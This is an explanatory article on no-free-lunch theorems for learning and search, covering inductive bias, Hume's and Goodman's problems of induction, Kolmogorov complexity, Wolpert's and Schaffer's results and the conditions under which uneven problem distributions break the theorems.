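# No-free-lunch theorems and whether the world favours some inductive biases

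## What a learner assumes before it sees data

No-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about the limits of learning and search. David Wolpert proved the best-known one for learning in the 1990s. It shows that no method of learning from examples predicts unseen cases better than any other, or better than blind guessing, when performance is averaged evenly over every possible problem. People, animals and machines still learn, and the usual explanation is that the problems they meet are not an even sample of the possible ones, because real problems tend to have short descriptions, smooth changes and recurring parts. If so, some ways of learning may suit our world as a whole, and different learners might come to resemble each other by adopting them.

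### Guessing a function from examples

The simplest kind of learning problem has a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and a target function, the true rule that assigns one output to each input. The learner receives training data, which are some of the inputs paired with their correct outputs, and must use them to produce a hypothesis, a guess at the whole rule. For a spam filter, the inputs are emails, the outputs are "spam" and "not spam", and the training data are emails that users have already labelled.

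A learner can score perfectly on its training data by storing them, so a perfect score there is little evidence that it will do well on other inputs. Wolpert's theorem is about off-training-set error, which counts mistakes only on inputs absent from the training data. Textbook theory more often uses the error on fresh data from the same source, which may repeat some training inputs. When repeats are rare, the two errors are nearly equal. The generalization gap is the difference between the error on fresh data and the error on the training data.

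*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example of how much the data leave open. Inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round at 19 as hours do on a clock. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. Each of the other sixteen inputs could go to any of nineteen outputs, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data, and exactly one nineteenth of them send 0 to any particular output. Almost everyone will guess f₁(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits equally well, since the product is zero at all three observed inputs, and it sends 0 to 9.

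People often defend f₁ by pointing to the size of its hypothesis class, the set of functions from which a learner may choose. f₁ is a straight line, and there are only 19² = 361 of those. To reach f₂, the learner needs a larger class, such as all cubics, which has 130,321 members. Nineteen different cubics pass through the three observed points, one for each possible output at 0, and the same would be true if the three outputs had been different. Finding a cubic that fits is therefore no evidence that the target function is a cubic. A line fits only one in nineteen of the ways to label three inputs, so finding one that fits is at least weak evidence that the target is a line. A learner with a large class is thus more prone to overfitting, which means choosing a hypothesis that matches the training data but does much worse on fresh data. If the class is so small that no member comes near the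 target function, the learner underfits, and its error is high even on the training data.

This defence fails, because f₂ belongs to a small class too. There are 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, the same as the number of lines. A learner that uses lines does well if the target is f₁ and badly if it is f₂, and the reverse is true of a learner that uses these cubics. Choosing the cubics to fit the data would give no protection against overfitting. But a learner could have committed to them from the start, and then the size of the class would be no argument against it. Ebtekar and colleagues ask why one class feels tailored when the other does not. Low polynomial degree is not a general answer, because the function that rounds a number down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe, yet low-degree polynomials fit it terribly.

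### Restriction and preference

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one prediction over another when the data allow both. "Bias" here does not imply prejudice or error. The standard definition, given by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in 1980 and quoted in Gordon and desJardins's survey, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts Mitchell's argument that learners cannot do without it. A learner that adds nothing to its training examples can only list them, and the list predicts nothing about new cases. To predict, a learner has to choose among the hypotheses that fit the examples. The grounds Mitchell suggested for choosing included factual knowledge of the subject, knowledge of where the data came from, analogy with earlier lessons and a preference for simplicity.

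A bias can be a restriction, which excludes some functions, or a preference, which only ranks them lower. Allowing the learner to use only straight lines is a restriction. Researchers in the 1980s already called these "exclusive" and "preferential" bias. They also had two measures of bias, strength and correctness, which *How to Shift Bias* takes from the computer scientist Paul Utgoff. A bias is strong if it concentrates the learner on few functions, and correct if it lets the learner reach the target. The stronger a preference is, the more examples it takes to overcome, whereas no number of examples can overcome a restriction.

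Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, turns a restriction into a preference with one line of algebra. Instead of forbidding high powers of x, he lets a polynomial have fifteen of them and adds a penalty to the measure of misfit:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γ^j · w_j², with γ > 1,

where w_j is the coefficient on the j-th power. With γ = 2, a coefficient on the tenth power costs 1,024 times as much as an equal constant term. The fit therefore uses low powers where they suffice and brings in high ones when the data demand them. Wilson compared this polynomial with a plain quadratic and with an unpenalised fifteenth-order one, on three curve-fitting problems of differing complexity and with varying amounts of data, and averaged over 100 fits. The penalised polynomial matched or beat both rivals throughout. He concludes that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably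 undesirable. Three invented curves are thin support for so general a claim, though the reasoning behind it is sound: a ranking costs less than a ban when it turns out to be wrong. It can still be wrong. On a target made almost entirely of high powers, this penalty would slow the learner down.

A prior, which assigns weights to hypotheses before any data are seen, can express both forms of bias. It restricts the learner by giving some hypotheses zero weight, and it expresses a preference by giving the others unequal weights. When the data contain no errors, Bayes' rule removes the hypotheses that conflict with the data and rescales the remaining weights proportionally so that they sum to one. Suppose a learner gives f₁ a weight of 0.9, f₂ a weight of 0.1 and everything else zero. The three examples above leave these weights unchanged because both functions fit them, so the learner's confidence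 that 0 goes to 0 comes entirely from the prior. Seeing 0 go to 9 would then rule out f₁ and give f₂ all the weight, while seeing 0 go to 5 would rule out both and leave the learner with no hypothesis.

Giving every function equal weight is a very strong assumption, although it looks unbiased. It means that the cases a learner has seen have no bearing on the ones it has not. Ebtekar and colleagues calculate that after the three examples, each of the nineteen outputs at 0 still has probability 1/19, and further examples at other inputs do not change this.

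### Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume asked what justifies inferences from seen cases to unseen ones. For example, bread that looks a certain way has always nourished us, so we expect the next such loaf to nourish us too. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's answer as a dilemma. The inference relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure logic cannot establish this principle, because nature could change course without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from the principle's past success to its future success already assumes the principle.

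Hume attributed our expectation that bread will nourish us to custom, an instinct that leads us to expect events that occurred together in the past to do so in the future. He did not tell anyone to give up this expectation, and he called the agreement between custom and the course of nature a kind of "pre-established harmony". In machine learning terms, custom is an inductive bias, and the harmony is a match between that bias and the world.

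Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, made the difficulty worse in the 1940s. Even if nature is regular and past patterns will continue, a learner still has to decide which patterns those are. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree, yet the first implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green and the second implies that it will be blue. There are endless other predicates of this kind. The function f₂ above is an arithmetical analogue of grue, since it agrees with f₁ at every observed input and differs from it elsewhere.

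A natural objection is that "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in its definition. Goodman replied by adding "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", and would find the date in our word. The two languages are formally symmetric. Norton (2004) argues in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that this symmetry is what was new in the riddle, since people had long known that a pattern can continue in many ways, but that relying on it also defeats the riddle. Goodman's own solution was that we project "green" because we have projected it successfully so often that it has become entrenched. This describes our bias accurately enough but gives no reason to think the bias is a good one.

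Machine-learning researchers, Wolpert among them, usually say that the no-free-lunch theorems express Hume's problem. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that they express Goodman's instead, based on how the proof works for yes-or-no outputs. For any concept that a learner classifies well, one can construct another that has the same answers on all the training data and the opposite answers everywhere else. The learner sees the same data and makes the same predictions in both cases, so whatever it gains over a coin toss on the first concept ("green") it loses on the second ("grue"). On Lauc's reading, the problem is that the data allow a learner to infer everything, whereas Hume's objection was that they justify nothing. He concedes that Goodman gave only one example while the theorem covers all concepts, but answers that one can restate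 Goodman's riddle as an average over all possible languages.

Another point in Lauc's favour is that the target function in these theorems stays the same from training to test, so the learner can still fail even though nature does not change. But the theorem does illustrate one half of Hume's dilemma, that logic alone cannot guarantee the success of any way of learning, because for each learner there is a consistent world in which it fails. The other half, that arguments from experience are circular, has no counterpart in the proof.

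### How rare short descriptions are

Most attempts to explain what is wrong with "grue" or f₂ appeal to simplicity. The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs a given object. Three people arrived at the idea independently. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), Ray Solomonoff (1964) wanted a theory of induction, Andrey Kolmogorov (1965) a measure of information and Gregory Chaitin (1966) a definition of randomness.

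Compare two strings of forty binary digits:

0101010101010101010101010101010101010101

0110001011101001110000101101110100011001

A program for the upper string only needs to print "01" twenty times. The lower one looks like a record of coin tosses, and the obvious program for it contains the whole string. At a million digits, the repeating string still has a program of a few dozen characters, while a program for a million real coin tosses will almost certainly be about as long as the record itself. The exact length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and no general method can find that program for every string, though any compressed file gives an upper limit on its length.

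Strings like the repeating one are extremely rare, and a short count shows how rare. There are 2^n strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by k bits or more, there must be a program of at most n − k bits that outputs it. The number of such programs is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1,

and each outputs at most one string. Divide by 2^n, and fewer than one string in 2^(k−1) can be shortened by k bits or more. For ten bits that is fewer than one string in 512, and for twenty bits fewer than one in 500,000. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* gives the same bound from the other side, as the share of strings that resist compression, and describes such strings as patternless, since any pattern would have made a shorter description possible.

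The count also applies to target functions. Suppose each input consists of ten yes-or-no features and the output is also yes or no. There are 1,024 possible inputs, so listing the outputs in order gives a string of 1,024 bits that fully defines the function. Fewer than one such function in 2^99 has a description at least a hundred bits shorter than this string. An even average over all functions is therefore an average over tables that almost never contain a pattern for a learner to find. A learner that prefers short descriptions will do well only if the problems that arise come from the tiny fraction of functions that have them. The theorems rule out a best bias over all possible problems, but they leave open whether there is one for the problems that arise in our world.

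## The theorems and their proofs

### Five labels seen, three unseen

The no-free-lunch theorems for learning all rest on one counting argument, which a problem with eight inputs can illustrate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal as inputs. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odourless, which makes eight kinds, and the target function labels each kind "tasty" or "not tasty". Their learner has seen six kinds, but the learner here has seen five: three cold kinds, none of them tasty, and the two hot, dull kinds, both tasty. The unseen kinds are A (cold, bright and smelly), B (hot, bright and odourless) and C (hot, bright and smelly).

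Temperature matches taste perfectly in the five labelled bowls. A sensible learner extends this pattern and predicts that A is not tasty and that B and C are. A contrary learner takes the same five labels and predicts the opposite for all three. Eight target functions fit the five labels, one for each way of labelling A, B and C.

| A | B | C | Sensible learner: number right | Contrary learner: number right |
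|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | not | not | 1 | 2 |
| not | not | tasty | 2 | 1 |
| not | tasty | not | 2 | 1 |
| not | tasty | tasty | 3 | 0 |
| tasty | not | not | 0 | 3 |
| tasty | not | tasty | 1 | 2 |
| tasty | tasty | not | 1 | 2 |
| tasty | tasty | tasty | 2 | 1 |

Each column of scores adds up to 12, an average of 1.5 right out of three. Any other learner would have the same average, because a prediction about a single bowl, such as that B is tasty, is right in four of the eight rows and wrong in the other four, and three predictions that are each right half the time average 1.5 right. Every learner that gives definite answers also has the same spread of scores, with all three right in one row, two right in three rows, one right in three rows and none right in one.

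The neat pattern in the five labels makes no difference. The labels could have come out in 32 ways, each leaving eight completions with an average of 1.5, so the average over all 256 target functions is also 1.5.

### The general count

Ebtekar and colleagues count the functions that fit the data in any finite problem. Suppose there are n inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct outputs at m inputs. Then exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and at any unseen input, each of the k outputs occurs in exactly k^(n−m−1) of them. For the proof, a function that fits the data can take any of k values at each of the n − m unseen inputs, which gives k^(n−m) combinations. Fixing its value at one of those inputs leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, which gives k^(n−m−1).

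In their example, a function's inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 18, and three of its outputs are known. That leaves 19^16 possible functions, of which 19^15 give each possible value at the unseen input 0. Averaged over all the remaining functions, a learner that predicts the sixteen unseen outputs gets 16/19 predictions right, slightly less than one in total.

The proof does not depend on how the learner arrives at its predictions, or even on whether its hypothesis fits the training data. All the remaining functions would have produced the same data, so no procedure can distinguish them from the data alone.

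Testing a hypothesis on held-out data does not solve this problem. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a statistician who draws a function at random from those that fit the data and checks it on some further inputs. With two further inputs in the example above, about one draw in 361 passes. If the statistician keeps drawing until one passes, that function is correct at five inputs, including the two tested, but still completely random at the other fourteen. Applying the same count to whole problems instead of single inputs gives a no-free-lunch theorem for learning a bias from past problems.

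### Wolpert's theorems and Schaffer's law

Wolpert circulated early versions of his results in 1992, and according to Sterkenburg and Grünwald he credits the name "no-free-lunch theorems" to the computer scientist D. Haussler. The main statement came in Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. It is more general than the count above because it allows random noise in the training labels, an uneven chance of meeting different inputs and many ways of scoring a mistake. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, gives this as a standard example of off-training-set cost:

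C(f, h, d) = Σ π(q) · L(f(q), h(q)) / Σ π(q), with both sums over the inputs q that are not in d.

Here f is the target function, d the training data and h the hypothesis the learner forms from d. Input q has probability π(q), and the loss L is the penalty for guessing h(q) when the truth is f(q). The division makes the probabilities of the unseen inputs sum to one.

The loss has to be homogeneous, meaning that every guess has the same collection of penalties as the true output runs through all its possible values. Zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, is homogeneous because each guess is right for one possible true output and wrong for all the others.

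Let P(C | f, m) be the probability that a learner with m training examples incurs cost C when the target function is f. Wolpert proved that, for any homogeneous loss, the sum of P(C | f, m) over all target functions f is the same for every learning algorithm. By a companion theorem, if all target functions have equal prior probability, the probability of each cost given a particular set of training data is also the same for every algorithm.

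The proof follows the oatmeal example. Once the training data are fixed, so is the learner's hypothesis. As f runs through all functions, its value at each unseen input runs through all possible outputs, independently of its values elsewhere. Because the loss is homogeneous, the penalties at that input form the same collection whatever the hypothesis predicts there. The weighted sum of penalties over all unseen inputs therefore has the same distribution for every hypothesis. The last step, averaging over the training data, also requires that the labels in the data depend only on the target's values at the inputs seen. Otherwise, the labels could carry information about the rest of the function.

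Learners can fail to tie when the loss is not homogeneous. Suppose the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 2 and the penalty is the square of the error. The average penalty over the three possible truths is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3 for a guess of 1 and (0 + 1 + 4)/3 = 5/3 for a guess of 0, so a learner that always answers 1 has an advantage before it sees any data. But the advantage comes entirely from guessing near the middle, and a learner that made the same guesses in the same proportions without looking at its data would do equally well. Wolpert shows more generally in a 1995 working paper that, for such losses, an algorithm is still equivalent on average to its own "randomized" version.

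Wolpert also proved a theorem that averages over priors instead of targets, to cover the case where target functions are not equally probable. If algorithm A does better than algorithm B for some priors, it does correspondingly worse over the rest. This is because swapping any two functions turns the set of all priors into itself, so the average of all priors gives every function the same weight. A learner's expected loss averaged over all priors is therefore its expected loss under the uniform prior. With a single unseen bowl, for example, predicting "tasty" does better for every prior that puts more than half the weight on "tasty", and predicting "not tasty" does better for the equally wide range of priors that put less than half there.

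Wolpert calls this the main message of the theorems. Knowing only that the real world is not uniform gives no reason to choose one algorithm over another, because the choice depends on which non-uniform prior is right. He also denies that the theorems assume a uniform universe, and describes the even average as a tool for comparing algorithms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over priors instead of targets settles nothing, since one can still ask why they should all count equally. Both points seem correct. The average over priors doesn't support the claim that all algorithms are actually equally good, but someone who favours a particular algorithm still has to say which prior favours it.

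*A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) states the result in terms of a learner's generalization performance, which is its accuracy on unseen inputs minus the accuracy of blind guessing. This quantity sums to zero over all learning situations, so good performance in some must be offset by an equal amount of bad performance in others. In the oatmeal table, the sensible learner beats 1.5 by a total of 3 in four rows and falls short of it by a total of 3 in the other four.

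The law also covers cases in which the features do not determine the label. Suppose bowls of kind B are tasty with probability p. A learner that predicts "tasty" is then wrong with probability 1 − p, and for every such target there is a mirror-image target on which it is wrong with probability p. If all values of p count equally, the errors average one half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that only the link from features to labels must be weighted evenly, and that each kind of bowl can appear with any probability.

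Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept the law but think it matters only in a uniformly random universe, because it sums performance over targets without weighting them by probability. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald summarise their reconstruction, the law reduces to the trivial fact that a prediction about an unseen case has an error of one half when averaged over both possible answers. That is a fair description of the proof, but the number of trusted procedures this fact applies to was surprising in the 1990s.

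### Why cross-validation ties with its opposite

Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between learning methods. The user sets aside part of the training data, trains each candidate method on the remainder, and measures its error on the part set aside. After repeating this with different parts, the user keeps the method with the lowest error. Wolpert invented anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method with the highest error. Averaged over all targets with zero-one loss, the two perform equally well.

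They tie because each of them, taken as a whole, is a rule for turning training data into predictions about unseen inputs, and the counting argument applies to every such rule. The examples set aside do not help, because off-training-set error excludes them as part of the training data, and under the uniform average their labels carry no information about the labels it does count.

Wolpert works through a case with two labels and two candidate methods. The "majority" method predicts the more common label in the training data, and the "anti-majority" method predicts the less common one. If the target gives every input the same label, cross-validation picks the majority method and is always right, while anti-cross-validation picks the anti-majority method and is always wrong. But suppose all five bowls seen so far were tasty and the three unseen ones are not. Cross-validation again picks the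 majority method and gets all three wrong, while anti-cross-validation gets all three right.

Leaving aside tied votes, the two procedures always make opposite predictions here, so their errors add up to one on every target. Cross-validation therefore does worse than a coin toss under any prior where anti-cross-validation does better than one. Wolpert points this out because one might have expected anti-cross-validation to fail too in a world where cross-validation fails.

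Most people will find it absurd to rate the two procedures as equally good. Wolpert himself describes cross-validation as the machine-learning form of science's assumption that the theory that best predicts one new experiment is likely to be the best at predicting another. The arithmetic is not in doubt, so anyone who refuses to treat the procedures as equal in practice is rejecting the equal weighting of targets.

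Wolpert proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify a link between reproducing the training data and doing well on other data. His 1996 paper extends this result to the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a widely used measure of how rich a hypothesis class is. Even together, a low training error, a class of small dimension and a large training set do not make a low off-training-set error probable.

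This is compatible with textbook learning theory, which proves that for small classes the error on the training data is usually close to the error on fresh data. The two results concern different probabilities. Suppose a hypothesis fixed in advance gets twenty out of twenty random examples right. If the target disagrees with the hypothesis on half of all inputs, the chance of this score is about one in a million. Textbook theory is about this kind of probability. But inferring the target from the score also requires knowing how common such targets are. If there are very many inputs and all functions have equal weight, nearly every function disagrees with the hypothesis on about half of them. The perfect score is then most likely a coincidence, and the hypothesis's expected accuracy on unseen inputs is one half.

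### The theorem for search

A learner that gets feedback after every prediction fares no better on average. In another example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, someone predicts on each of three mornings whether that day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier days turned out. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners, because a learner must have a prediction for each of seven records (one before the first day, two before the second and four before the third), and 2^7 = 128. Each learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one.

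To see why, suppose we know the learner's rule and its record of hits and misses. If it predicted "tasty" on the first day and missed, the oatmeal was not tasty. From the rule and that outcome, we can work out its prediction for the second day, then use the second hit or miss to work out what happened that day, and so on. Each record therefore corresponds to exactly one history, whichever learner we chose.

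Wolpert and William Macready proved the theorem for search in 1997, and much the same reasoning explains it. A search algorithm looks for a high value of some function f by evaluating f at one point after another, and it may use the values found so far to decide where to look next. Suppose there are finitely many points and possible values, and that the algorithm never evaluates the same point twice. The theorem is that

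Σ P(v₁, …, v_m | f, a), summed over all functions f, is the same for every search algorithm a,

where v₁, …, v_m are the first m values that the algorithm finds, in order. Any measure of success that depends only on those values, such as the highest one found in m evaluations, therefore has the same average for all algorithms.

In outline, the proof starts with a deterministic algorithm and any sequence of m values. The algorithm's first point is fixed, the first value determines its second point, the first two values determine its third, and so on. The sequence thus fixes the function at m different points and leaves it free everywhere else. With n points and k possible values, exactly k^(n−m) functions produce that sequence, whatever the algorithm. A randomized algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, so it has the same average.

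For example, there are sixteen functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four points in a row. One algorithm starts at the left end, moves to the neighbouring point if it finds a 1 and jumps to the far end if it finds a 0. Another starts at the same point but jumps after a 1 and moves to the neighbour after a 0. With either algorithm, the first two evaluations give each of the four possible pairs of values for exactly four functions, so each algorithm finds a 1 within two evaluations for twelve of the sixteen. Staying near a good value helps only if good values tend to lie close together, which is not the case over all sixteen functions.

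The theorem excludes algorithms that repeat points because re-evaluating a point wastes a step, so such an algorithm can do worse than one that never repeats. The theorem compares algorithms by their number of evaluations and does not count the computing time spent choosing them. The tie also holds over any smaller set of functions that contains every rearrangement of each function's values.

### A version without an average

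Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's machine learning textbook has a no-free-lunch theorem that puts no weights on targets. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald present it, the learner assigns each input one of two labels and trains on at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs. Its error is the ordinary error on newly drawn data, which can include inputs seen in training. For every learner, there is some task on which its expected error is at least 1/4, although another learner has no error on the same task.

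The proof uses an average over targets only to show that a bad target exists. The target is chosen at random from all functions, and inputs are drawn uniformly. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* uses the same argument for its version of the theorem. Since the learner has seen at most half of the inputs, the next input is unseen with probability at least 1/2. On an unseen input, the learner is wrong with probability 1/2 because the target is random. Its expected error over all targets is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so at least one target gives an error of 1/4 or more.

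The other learner, which solves the task, can simply ignore its data and always output that particular target. This makes the second half of the theorem less impressive than it sounds, but it does show that the task can be solved.

The complaint about a uniformly random universe does not apply to this theorem, because its conclusion does not depend on how probable any task is. But the conclusion is also weaker. It rules out a learner that succeeds on every task, but it does not show that all learners are equal, or that anybody will meet the tasks on which a given learner fails. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this is the lesson worth keeping. They state it for "data-only" learners, which are fixed rules that take in only data. Each of them fails to do well on some task on which another does well.

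They also cite work by the philosopher Gordon Belot in which this weaker statement holds but equality fails. Belot studied computable rules for predicting endless binary sequences. For each rule, he found another that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too, so some rules are strictly better than others but none is best. He also found that each rule has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the first rule fails.

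### What the theorems leave untouched

Ordinary error on fresh data gives a learner credit for remembering what it has seen, and no average over possible labelings removes that credit. In the oatmeal problem, a learner that remembers its five labels and guesses the other three gets 6.5 of the eight kinds right on average, while one that ignores its data gets four. Wolpert uses off-training-set error to separate memory from generalization, which ordinary error mixes, but he does not claim that it is the one correct measure.

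The theorems also compare only the learners' average errors, and don't limit how two learners' errors vary together across targets. In a problem with two inputs, for example, the learner sees the label of one input, chosen at random, and must predict the label of the other. One learner copies the label it saw, and another always answers "yes". The table gives their expected errors.

| Labels of the two inputs | Copying learner | "Yes" learner |
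|---|---|---|
| no, no | 0 | 1 |
| yes, yes | 0 | 0 |
| yes, no | 1 | 1/2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The averages are equal, as they must be, but the copying learner wins on only one target and loses on two. Wolpert's slogan that A beats B on as many targets as B beats A is therefore only loosely true, as he acknowledges. The total margin by which each learner beats the other is the same. But the copying learner never does worse than its rival by more than 1/2, while the "yes" learner does worse by 1 when both labels are "no". Wolpert calls differences of this kind head-to-head minimax distinctions. One can use them to build a learner that never falls far behind a chosen set of rivals, though he adds that conventional Bayesian decision theory does not treat them as a reason to prefer one algorithm to another.

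Co-evolutionary search, in which candidates compete against opponents, is also an exception to the theorem for search. A program might look for a strong chess strategy this way, by playing strategies against each other. Wolpert reports that some algorithms do have an advantage in this kind of search, even under the even average. In a small example, there are two candidates and two opponents, every game is a win or a loss, and the aim is to name a candidate that beats both opponents. The search can play only one game, and it uses the first candidate. If that candidate loses, it cannot beat both opponents, while the second still has a one-in-four chance of doing so. If the first candidate wins, its chance rises to one in two. A search that names the first candidate after a win and the second after a loss therefore succeeds in 3/8 of the sixteen possible sets of results, while a search that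 does the opposite succeeds in 1/8. The search theorem does not apply because success also depends on games that the search never played.

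## How an uneven spread of problems breaks the theorems

### Performance as a match between learner and world

Learners tie in Wolpert's theorems because every target function has the same weight. For any other weighting, Wolpert writes a learner's expected cost, given its training data d, as

E(C | d) = Σ P(h | d) · P(f | d) · C(f, h, d), summed over all targets f and hypotheses h.

P(h | d) is the probability that the learner responds to data d with hypothesis h, so it describes only the learner. P(f | d) describes only the world, as the probability that f is the target given the same data. C(f, h, d) is the loss from holding h when the target is f. We can multiply the two probabilities because the learner has access to the target only through the data. The expected loss is low when the learner gives high probability to hypotheses close to the probable targets.

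In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) calls this match "alignment" and describes performance as an inner product of two lists of numbers, one for the algorithm and one for the world. His example is the travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on it, and he presumes their algorithms are now aligned with the instances that interest them, although nobody has written down how probable each instance is.

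In the oatmeal problem, eight completions remain after five labels. Suppose that with probability one half temperature determines taste, and that otherwise all eight completions are equally likely. The sensible learner gets all three unseen bowls right in the first case and averages 1.5 in the second, for an overall average of 2.25. The contrary learner gets none right in the first case and averages 1.5 in the second, for an overall average of 0.75. If all eight completions are instead equally likely from the start, both learners average 1.5.

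*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that giving every possible problem equal weight implies that, after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard equal weighting as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

Unequal weights do not always break the tie. Suppose that an even number of the eight kinds of bowl are tasty, and that all targets obeying this rule are equally likely. The rule excludes half of the 256 targets. Two of the five labelled kinds are tasty, so either none or two of the unseen kinds are, which leaves four completions. Each unseen kind is tasty in two of them, so both learners still average 1.5 errors. Although the rule is simple and completely reliable, it helps only a learner that has seen seven kinds and can work out the eighth. With two labels and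 zero-one loss, learners tie on a given set of training data exactly when each unseen input is equally likely to have either label, which is a weaker condition than all targets being equally likely.

### Closure under permutation

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001) proved the corresponding condition for search, and Igel and Toussaint start from their theorem in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. When the functions in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms that never repeat a point tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the inputs always produces another function in the set. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains that the algorithms tie because every arrangement of the remaining values stays equally likely, so even knowing how many untested points have each value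 does not help.

For example, four functions assign 1 to exactly one of four points and 0 to the rest. They form a closed set, and a search finds the 1 at its first attempt for one function in four, wherever it starts. If we add the function with 1s at the first two points, but not its five other arrangements, the set is no longer closed. A search that starts at the first point then finds a 1 immediately for two of the five functions, while a search that starts at the last point does so for only one.

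Closed sets are rare, and Igel and Toussaint calculate how rare. Two functions are shuffles of each other if each output occurs equally often in both, so a closed set has to include all or none of the functions in each such group. The share of non-empty sets that are closed is

(2^C(|X|+|Y|−1, |X|) − 1) / (2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1),

where |X| is the number of inputs, |Y| is the number of outputs and the binomial coefficient C(|X|+|Y|−1, |X|) is the number of groups. Three inputs and two outputs give eight functions in four groups (those with no 1s, one, two or three). There are then 2⁴ − 1 = 15 closed sets out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255, or about 6%. With eight inputs there are nine groups and 256 functions, and the share is 511/(2^256 − 1), about 4 × 10^−75. (Igel and Toussaint print a figure below 10^−170 for this case, which does not follow from their formula.)

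This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it treats every set of functions as equally likely to be the one we face, the same sort of assumption that people reject in the original theorems. Igel and Toussaint recognise this and ask whether the few closed sets might be the important ones. They answer that real problems usually have some inputs that are near each other and a limit on how much the output can change between them.

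For example, suppose the temperature can vary by up to fifteen degrees over a day but never changes by more than five degrees from one hour to the next. If we shuffle the hourly temperatures of a day with the full range so that the coldest and warmest become neighbours, the new record has a jump of fifteen degrees. This breaks the limit, so the new record is not in the set of possible records, and the set is not closed under shuffling. The same argument works whenever the limit on jumps between neighbours is smaller than the largest range in the set. Only one feature of the inputs needs to have neighbours in this sense.

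Breaking closure is easy and may give a search very little advantage. There are 256 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each corner of a cube. In two of them, every corner differs from all its neighbours, which gives four local minima (corners with a lower value than all their neighbours), the maximum possible. If we exclude these two functions as unrealistic, the set is no longer closed. A search that tries a corner and then one of its neighbours finds a 1 for 190 of the remaining 254 functions, while a search that tries a corner and then one two edges away finds a 1 for 191. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint say that a violated condition allows at least a "free appetizer", which seems a fair description of the one-function advantage here.

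The same paper extends the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. Search algorithms then tie exactly when any two functions that are shuffles of each other are equally probable. A world where high values are much more common than low ones can meet this condition, so even a very uneven world can give no algorithm an advantage.

To prove that the condition is necessary, Igel and Toussaint take a function f and a shuffled version of it, g, that has a different probability. One algorithm visits all the points in a fixed order. Another visits them in a different order, chosen so that it finds the same list of values on g as the first finds on f. If a run scores 1 for producing exactly that list and 0 otherwise, the first algorithm's expected score is the probability of f and the second's is the probability of g. These scores differ, but nobody would choose an algorithm by this measure,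 and the theorem guarantees only that some algorithms differ on some measure. Igel and Toussaint also note that a randomly chosen distribution has probability zero of meeting the condition. It doesn't follow that most distributions are far from meeting it, just as most coins can be close to fair even if none is exactly fair.

Closure under permutation is also the wrong test for whether a no-free-lunch result holds for learning. The set that contains only the all-0 function and the all-1 function is closed under permutation, so every search performs equally well on it, but a learner that sees one label can predict all the others.

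### As many priors on each side

*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) reports that many researchers concluded from the rarity of closed sets that the theorems matter little in practice. However, Wolpert's theorem about priors shows that "as many priors" favour learner A over learner B as the reverse, so unevenness alone is no reason to prefer either.

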